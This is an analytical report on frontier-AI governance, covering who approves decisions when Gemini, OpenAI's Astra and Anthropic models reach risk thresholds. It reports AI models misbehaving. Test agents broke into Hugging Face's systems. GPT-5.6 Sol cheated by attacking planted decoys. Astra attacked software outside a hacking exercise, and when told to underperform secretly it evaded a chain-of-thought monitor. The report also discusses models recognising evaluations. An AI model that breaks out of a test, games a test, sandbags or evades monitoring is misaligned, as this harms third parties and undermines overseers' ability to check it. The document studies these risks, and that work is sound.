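The governance function also decides when Google may skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, on the grounds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. Google DeepMind put this exemption in a footnote to version 3.1.

The reasoning is sound but limited. If twenty vetted researchers can safely use a model able to help with a serious cyberattack, they can safely use one whose abilities are unknown. Such early access also helps Google find problems, because outside testers can't report on a model until they have it.

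The footnote is harder to apply to the safety case, because it calls for one "where a CCL has been reached" and Google is skipping the assessment that would establish this. The most sensible interpretation is that staff should write the safety case as though the model had reached the CCL, although the text doesn't quite require that. The footnote also sets no maximum number of testers and no deadline for the full assessment, so both depend on the judgement of the same unnamed body.

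### The Launch Review forum

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". This is the clearest public statement of who approves anything in Google's process. The forum may well be the "appropriate governance function" that the framework refers to but doesn't identify, though the framework came out two months after the report and doesn't mention the forum. The report doesn't name the forum's members or chair, or explain whether the forum can refuse a launch that the head of the laboratory wants.

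If the forum reviews every launch, it would review a model that scored 74 in the invented example after all. But a forum that decides whether to launch a product is answering a different question from a council that decides whether a response plan is good enough. The plan is partly about preparing for the next model, which doesn't exist yet and so has no launch to review.

The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its role is advisory, and Google presents it as separate from the forums that deal with particular launches. The report's account of Google's governance doesn't mention any of the three councils from version 2.0. Shortly before the report, in December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025)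 wrote that one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, was monitoring emerging risks and reviewing safety assessments.

### Is the governance text too thin?

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the current version, considered it an improvement overall but called the new governance section "thin". It also objected that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The complaint is hard to dispute on the text alone, since those three sentences don't identify who would have to approve a dangerous model.

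Google may have more detail than it has published. If responsibilities are "clearly defined", somebody has presumably written the definitions down. Developers now have legal duties to describe their governance, and regulators may see more than the public does. Confidentiality could justify withholding security procedures or the names of staff whom an attacker might target, but it is a weak reason to withhold the names of councils, two of which Google DeepMind still described on its website in March 2026.

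A better reason not to name the roles is that a reorganisation can make the names outdated, and Google had a large one a few months after publishing version 3.1. Demis Hassabis, who had led Google DeepMind since its founding, became its chair, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory and reports to Pichai. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

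In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The team's work includes testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The move may also affect the Responsibility and Safety Council, since King co-chaired it as DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility.

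A framework that named all these people and teams would have gone out of date within five months. Google could avoid that by naming an office instead of a person, as OpenAI does when it gives the final decision to its chief executive or someone they designate. It could also keep a short list of approvers on its website and update it when the organisation changes. Currently, Google can give the decision to different people, with different incentives, without changing its framework, and outsiders may learn of it only if a journalist reports it.

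## What has Google done when Gemini models reached alert thresholds?

Google has reported that at least four Gemini models reached an alert threshold in 2025 and early 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the threshold for hacking, and Deep Think also reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google released all four with safeguards and eventually concluded that none had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It named the council that reviewed Deep Think's safety case, but three months later it referred only to its "internal decision making processes" for Gemini 3 Pro.

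### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which summarises a model's testing and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google said a report on the model was forthcoming.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared a week later, on 16 April, and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The introduction to the updated card of 9 May left this out. Google DeepMind published a full technical report in June.

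Google was still calling the model a preview, and its policy was to publish a detailed technical report only after a model family's general release. Waiting makes sense for ordinary performance scores, which may change before the final version, but it is harder to defend for dangerous abilities, because people can misuse a preview too.

The delay mattered more because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, though not the CCL itself. At the time, a model reached this CCL if it could cut the cost of major cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarised Google's response as more frequent testing and faster deployment of safeguards.

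Google DeepMind confirmed in August that it had deployed safeguards and was still testing "at a higher frequency", but it did not give the old or new interval between tests. It published results from hacking tests in June, August and November 2025 and February 2026. Those dates follow the release of new models, so they don't show whether testing became more frequent.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, step by step

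Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, contains the fullest public account of how Google handled an alert.

The new alert was for the weapons CCL, which at the time applied to a model that could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every biology and chemistry benchmark Google reported. Google then asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through specific attack scenarios with the model and estimate how much it would improve an attacker's chances. They found that it helped substantially more than searching the web at some stages. Google DeepMind decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, mainly because of the experts' assessment and the model's general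 abilities, but could not yet tell whether it had also reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* was in force at the time. The table compares its main steps with what Google disclosed about this case.

| Step in the framework | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Run early warning evaluations | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert testing, and interim results from outside groups |
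| Decide whether the model has reached the alert threshold | Google DeepMind said it had, mainly on expert judgement |
| Assess how close the model is to the CCL | Still unfinished at launch |
| Draw up a response plan | A list of safeguards, but no mention of a response plan |
| Have a governance body approve the plan | None |
| Protect the model's weights | Google DeepMind said its security already met the level recommended for this CCL |
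| Have a governance body find the safety case adequate before general release | The Responsibility and Safety Council "reviewed" it before launch; no date or verdict given |
| Keep assessing the model after release | In November, Google DeepMind said later analysis had confirmed that the model was below the CCL |

The council's review went further than the framework strictly required. Version 2.0 called for a safety case when a model had reached a CCL, but Google DeepMind prepared one because it could not rule out that the model had done so. There is no public sign that anyone approved the response plan, although the council may have considered it together with the safety case.

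"Reviewed" does not establish that the council accepted the safety case. Elsewhere in the card, in a passage about ordinary content safety, Google DeepMind wrote that the council "made release decisions". That is a stronger role than making recommendations, which is how Google DeepMind described the council's role in 2023. Most likely, the council saw the safety case and approved the launch. Google has not disclosed whether any members objected or whether the council set conditions.

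The safeguards included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, limits on how much people could use it, and software that flagged suspicious use for human reviewers. Google could disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model. Red teams also tried to get around the safeguards.

The monitoring ran after the model had answered, so it could be more thorough but could not block answers. Google DeepMind argued that building such a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives the company more chances to notice. This argument is good for an attacker who relies on the model throughout, but weaker for one who needs help with a single difficult step.

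Deep Think also still met the alert threshold for hacking. On a "key skills" test, in which the model must break into simulated systems and retrieve hidden information, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. It did not reach the alert threshold for AI research, averaging 0.96 on a scale where a human-written solution scores 1. It was also below the CCLs for deceptive behaviour, solving 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth.

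### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

By November 2025, the hacking test was nearly too easy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The model used an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google counted both because its experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

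These scores depend partly on how many attempts the model gets, because it needs only one success to solve a challenge. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of solving the challenge within 50 attempts, and an 87% chance within 100. Google gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 75. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools. Google DeepMind acknowledged that these differences rule out a strict comparison, and said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately.

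It is also unclear where the alert threshold was. Deep Think met it after solving 4 hard challenges, yet Google DeepMind wrote that solving 11 "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which suggests a lower score might not have been enough. Google had rewritten the CCL in September, so it may have moved the alert threshold too, or the experts may have relied on more than the score.

To find out whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the CCL, Google tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate entire attacks. The model could not complete any of them from start to finish, and Google DeepMind took these preliminary results as confirmation that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL.

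But the CCL concerns how much a model helps human attackers, and a person could join up stages that the model can only complete separately. A model that completed most of every attack would still score 0 out of 13. Google DeepMind had also warned, about Deep Think, that a test of autonomous hacking could not rule out significant help to people. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, it had other evidence. Outside testers found that hard tasks were still difficult for the model, and Google's own security experts reviewed the results before deciding.

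Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for weapons that Deep Think had reached, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions and about as well on a virology test. Google had changed this CCL too, so that the model's help now had to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm.

Google also had new evidence, including preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared how well novices did laboratory work using AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with how well they did it using only the internet. Without a result for Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the new wording. Google kept its weapons safeguards in place as a precaution.

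Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert threshold for AI research. In a study with 610 participants, it was no better at manipulating people than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not come near the alert threshold for manipulation. It was also below the CCLs for misalignment, and scored the same as Deep Think on situational awareness and stealth.

Google DeepMind judged the model acceptable to deploy because it had not reached any CCL. The report does not identify the person or body that "reviewed and approved" the launch, or give a date. By then, version 3.0 of the framework had dropped the requirement for a governance body to approve the response plan.

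ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, quotes the passage on hacking from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). According to the passage, Google DeepMind did extra testing because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable and had also reached the alert threshold, but not the CCL. Its reported response was to "continue to deploy mitigations". This is some evidence that an alert for one model leads to closer testing of the next.

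### The Gemini 4 models

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts (eNCA, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google wanted to prevent hackers from misusing it. The experts received the model without the usual guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

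A head start like this gives defenders time to fix such flaws before attackers have the same tool. The restriction alone does not prove that Argon had reached a threshold, or show who decided to impose the restriction.

Google set out its approach to Gemini 4 Argon's safety on 13 October, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. It covers the CCLs for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and the lower Tracked Capability Levels for weapons and loss of control. On AI research, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although the model was automating parts of the work with people still involved. The report also has sections on whether the safeguards cover the right requests and how well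 they withstand attempts to bypass them.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model and its cybersecurity abilities state of the art. It too went first to cyber defenders, and Google took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in a software directory. Google reported a score of 54.8% on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with the guardrails off. That score is hard to interpret under the framework without an alert threshold to compare it with.

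Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers thirteen days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, listed Argon but not Carbon. Its newest entry was dated 5 November, five days before Carbon's wider release, so the index may have been out of date, or Google may have published the safety results elsewhere. If Google had not yet published them, the public was using Carbon before it could read the safety findings, as had happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

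### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, such as the AI research benchmark, which is open source. Google leaves out two of the benchmark's seven tasks because they need internet access. The hacking challenges that triggered the alerts are harder to check because an outside company developed them for Google, and the reports include scores and general descriptions but not the challenges.

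Independent groups also tested the models with their own methods, but Google mostly did not name the groups, and their findings are available only in Google's summary. They tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind said was not materially different from the final one. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised it was in an artificial environment. A model that recognises this could deliberately underperform and stay below an alert threshold. Google DeepMind looked for such behaviour and found none, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check that finding.

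Google's response is harder to verify than its test results. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports include its full evaluation results and "mitigation plans." In late July 2026, the only model listed there was Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the safeguards in general terms, such as guardrails that "may include" filters, and does not state how often attackers got past them.

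It is also hard to tell which safeguards Google added because of an alert. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google's standard approach includes applying safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, so some of the measures in these reports might have been in place anyway. A dated response plan, even with the sensitive parts removed, would show what changed after the alert and who agreed to it.

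Google's index gives only one date for each model card, usually that of the latest update, so it may not show when a card was first published. It lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's card under 27 June 2025, but the first version came out in April, about three weeks after the model's launch.

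## Who decides at OpenAI, and what happened when Astra reached the Critical level?

Unlike Google, OpenAI names who makes the final decision: the chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. In 2026 OpenAI applied this rule to Astra, the first model it placed at its highest risk level, Critical. OpenAI has disclosed that both the advisory group and the company's leadership judged Astra's safeguards before the release on 3 September. It has not disclosed who decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, or who stopped and restarted the training of its most advanced models.

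### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm with "no ready precedent".

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
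| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

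A model at the High level needs strong enough safeguards before release and strong enough security during development. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. It also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

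OpenAI had not published such a standard when it adopted this version of the framework in April 2025. The appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. OpenAI explained that none of its models had reached Critical and that it expected to update the framework before one did. If a model reached Critical before that update, the company would have to work out the standard while deciding what to do with the model.

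### How a decision reaches the chief executive

Staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also considers the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds them inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid needless delay, but it means the advisers weigh the disruption to the company before the chief executive does. If their advice is mild, outsiders can't tell whether they thought the danger was small or the disruption too great.

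The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means one person, either the chief executive or a designee. The framework doesn't restrict who the designee can be, so Altman, the current chief executive, could hand the decision to the head of safety or to the head of the product waiting to launch. It also doesn't require OpenAI to disclose who made the decision.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one year and can then reappoint them. It also picks the chair, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation may reflect the chair's view when members disagree. OpenAI uses renewable one-year terms to balance experience with fresh perspectives, but they also let Leadership remove a member who keeps objecting by not renewing the appointment.

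OpenAI's staff provide some check on this. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. If the group advised against a release and Altman went ahead anyway, an employee could find out. OpenAI would give the public its reasons for releasing the model, but the framework doesn't require it to include the group's advice.

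If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the group to handle a report urgently, and the chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with Leadership. Leadership can also act without the group, which is useful when someone needs to stop a dangerous model at night or over a weekend. But this power isn't limited to stopping models, so Leadership could also use it to release one without waiting for the group's advice. OpenAI could prevent this by letting Leadership bypass the group only to add restrictions.

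OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The framework doesn't assign this judgement to anyone, so it presumably falls to Leadership, which makes all final decisions.

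### The board and OpenAI Ireland

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI's documents differ on how much power it has. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The version of the Preparedness Framework published two months later doesn't mention this authority and leaves it to the full board to reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

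The committee may still be able to delay a release, since the framework does not withdraw that power. But it can only do so if it learns about the release in time. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" without requiring Leadership to consult it before a launch, even for a Critical model.

The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, divides legal responsibility between two OpenAI companies (OpenAI, 2026). It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American company, is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. For European purposes, the Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk, the EU's term for the most serious risks from these models.

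A model released in Europe therefore has a second set of overseers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Irish directors can refuse a model that the chief executive has approved. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases, but the framework doesn't mention the Irish company.

The newer document is also vague about training. It says a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't identify who approves it. OpenAI does promise to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what changes could invalidate that reasoning.

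### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, traces the incident to the test's hardest problems. Astra was not involved, and this was not the September escape that Altman and Brockman later cited in their proposal for common limits.

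OpenAI then designed a test to see whether a model would do something similar again. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted decoys in the surrounding computer systems, so that a model could cheat by attacking those systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the decoys in about 55% of attempts when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never attacked them.

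OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post from 1 September, says the safeguards in its products at the time would probably have prevented the break-in. This suggests that the agents were running without them. Testing models that way makes sense because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. The Preparedness Framework tells testers to use a version that rarely refuses. But this means testers may be using the most dangerous version of a model. The advisory group mainly reviews deployments, but this harm happened during a test.

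OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with access to tools and other software, and is rewarded for doing well. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not every test and training run in which a model used tools.

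### Astra, from 7 to 28 August

Soon after the incident, OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

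By 18 August, many projects involving Astra were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards.

OpenAI had also changed who could stop a run. Its new monitoring system checks for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining unauthorised access or trying to defeat its safeguards. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

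The advisory group and the chief executive do not have to meet first, and if the teams are unsure, the default is to stop. This is better for emergencies than the framework's fast track, which relies on the chair and Leadership coordinating a response. The drawback is that monitoring adds roughly 20%, by OpenAI's estimate, to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The post also leaves out who can let a paused run continue, and that person will often be under the most pressure to approve it.

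On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and said in the same post that some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

### Did the framework require a pause?

Press reports linked these pauses to the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had found Astra to be a Critical risk and that the framework "had committed OpenAI to pausing model development" at that level to work out more safeguards.

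The framework does contain a commitment of this kind, and its wording is stronger than Fortune's because it calls for a halt. But the halt has no minimum length and lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security. After that, the framework's other rule applies, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place during development.

Fortune's report also went further than OpenAI's findings at the time. On 18 August OpenAI said only that Astra might be Critical, and it did not confirm this until 1 September. The instruction to halt applies to models that have Critical capabilities, and it is debatable whether that includes a model for which OpenAI merely can't rule them out. The requirement for additional safeguards during development also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

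The two-week pause is a poor example of the rule being applied. OpenAI dated the pause from the Hugging Face incident, and it covered several of the latest models, not only Astra. Fortune quoted the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but OpenAI linked the pause itself to the incident in its September post.

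Axios reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, which is closer to the framework's text. OpenAI did roughly that, holding back the work that did not meet the new controls and continuing with the rest.

Whether OpenAI also obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when it specified the Critical standard. If the stricter controls it announced on 7 August counted as that standard, any required halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. If they did not, and Astra was already Critical by then, OpenAI should have stopped all development of the model. The closest thing to a Critical standard in its public statements from those weeks is a post explaining what safeguards for a model like Astra need to achieve, which it published on 1 September, four days into the large run.

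OpenAI may have settled the standard internally before it restarted the run. That would satisfy the framework, which doesn't require the standard to be public. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it was still planning the update.

### The evidence on Astra

The case for calling Astra Critical rested mainly on its attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts asked it to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, both well protected. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra found such flaws in both and built working attacks in less than two days.

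Astra also got a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark. OpenAI did not put much weight on that score, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws during training. The company built a new version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two more previously unknown flaws during the test.

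Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges.

A model can reach the Critical threshold by exploiting flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the framework doesn't specify how many. On a strict reading, a browser and an operating system might not be enough. OpenAI took the more cautious view, even though it meant more work and a slower release. Another company could have rated the model High based on the same results, so it matters who made the judgement.

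In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treated Astra as High, partly as a precaution, and found that it had not reached Critical. OpenAI admits that it is hard to set the passing scores on its newest tests for Critical biological capabilities. It based the scores on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used experimental data for one test. Astra did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

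### What OpenAI accepted when it released Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first warned that the model might be Critical. The company had trained it to refuse more harmful requests and was stricter with accounts that it considered risky. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to widen access to approved defenders later. It also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model, so that software could pause a task if Astra seemed to be acting without permission.

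The hardest question was how well that monitoring would work. It relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test without being caught. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company probably could not catch it reliably.

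Other results were better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a specialised monitor that could see the model's actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt. The production system was less reliable, and sometimes did not rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team. Astra also showed no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

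OpenAI argued for releasing Astra anyway because the model was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra committed about half as many serious violations as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed security restrictions more often.

Astra often recognises tests, which weakens this argument. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence that the model was safe, partly because it had only three days for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise. This happened in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention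 internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the institute couldn't be sure it would do the same in real life.

The release may still have been the right decision. Four outside companies tried to get around Astra's several layers of safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But accepting these uncertainties required judgement, which the framework leaves to Leadership. OpenAI says it will not let its ability to monitor models decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that they are safe, but it has not published that limit.

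### Who made each decision?

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive's role or the board, and it attributes every decision to "we" or "us". The system card is more specific about the release.

| Decision | Whom OpenAI named |
|---|---|
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Nobody |
| Conclude on 6 August that Critical could not be ruled out | Nobody |
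| Restart the large training run on 28 August | Nobody |
| Designate Astra as Critical | Nobody |
| Accept Astra's safeguards for public launch | The advisory group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" made the determination |
| Place GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two later models, below Critical in cybersecurity | The advisory group found enough evidence to recommend this |

The public record therefore matches the framework on the decision to release Astra. The advisory group gave its advice, and leadership decided. OpenAI used almost the same sentence for the launches of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for a set of always-on agents built on Astra. It did not disclose whether Altman or a designee made the decision, whether any advisers disagreed, or whether they attached conditions. The passage that explains who judged the safeguards sufficient also doesn't mention the board committee,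 though the committee may have reviewed the release privately.

The advisory group probably also recommended calling Astra Critical. The framework gives it the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and less than three weeks later OpenAI credited it with finding that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna fell below the threshold. Oddly, the company did not name the group when Astra crossed the threshold. This may only be a difference in drafting, since different people often write different parts of such a long document.

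The decisions about training are harder to trace. The framework mainly describes the group's work on deployments, although it can apply to a model still in development if OpenAI thinks the model may pose a severe risk before release. It has no separate step for approving the restart of a run that OpenAI has halted. Leadership makes "all final decisions", so on paper Altman or someone he chose was responsible for the restart. In practice, the head of research or security may have made the decision, and OpenAI's account is consistent with either. In September 2026 the company issued guidelines on preparing safety documentation before training runs, so whoever approves a run should at least have documentation to examine.

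### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In mid-August, between the first warning about Astra and the release, reports appeared that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had moved the team's work into other groups as part of a reorganisation before selling shares to the public, five months after hiring the team's leader from Anthropic. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gave a similar account and raised concerns about weaker safety oversight. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team.

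OpenAI and its critics may partly be disagreeing about words. If the same people still run the same tests but report to different managers, it could be true both that the work continues, as OpenAI says, and that the team is gone, as its critics say. Testing did continue in some form, since OpenAI published detailed results on Astra's dangerous capabilities about two weeks later.

A reorganisation would not have removed an approver, because the Preparedness Framework gives formal roles to the advisory group, Leadership and the board, not the Preparedness team. The only related post in the Frontier Governance Framework is the Head of Preparedness, one of several people who can propose changes to that document. But the advisory group depends on the reports it receives, and if the people who write them now work for managers whose main job is to get models finished, they may find it harder to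 report a result that would delay one.

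## Who decides at Anthropic when a threshold is reached?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The board of directors and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of it afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI research, but it identified who made that judgement only as "we".

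### Two executives, a board and a Trust

The rules are in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

A decision usually starts with a Risk Report. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the models. After approving the report, they "promptly" send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments.

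Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee responsible for approving decisions to develop or release models, checking major contracts against the policy, and settling what the policy means when its wording is unclear. The officer has more power than any member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which mostly makes recommendations. If a decision needs the agreement of both the officer and the chief executive, the officer can block a release by refusing. But the policy doesn't explain what happens when the two disagree. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or whether the chief executive can dismiss them, and an officer who fears dismissal may hesitate to refuse.

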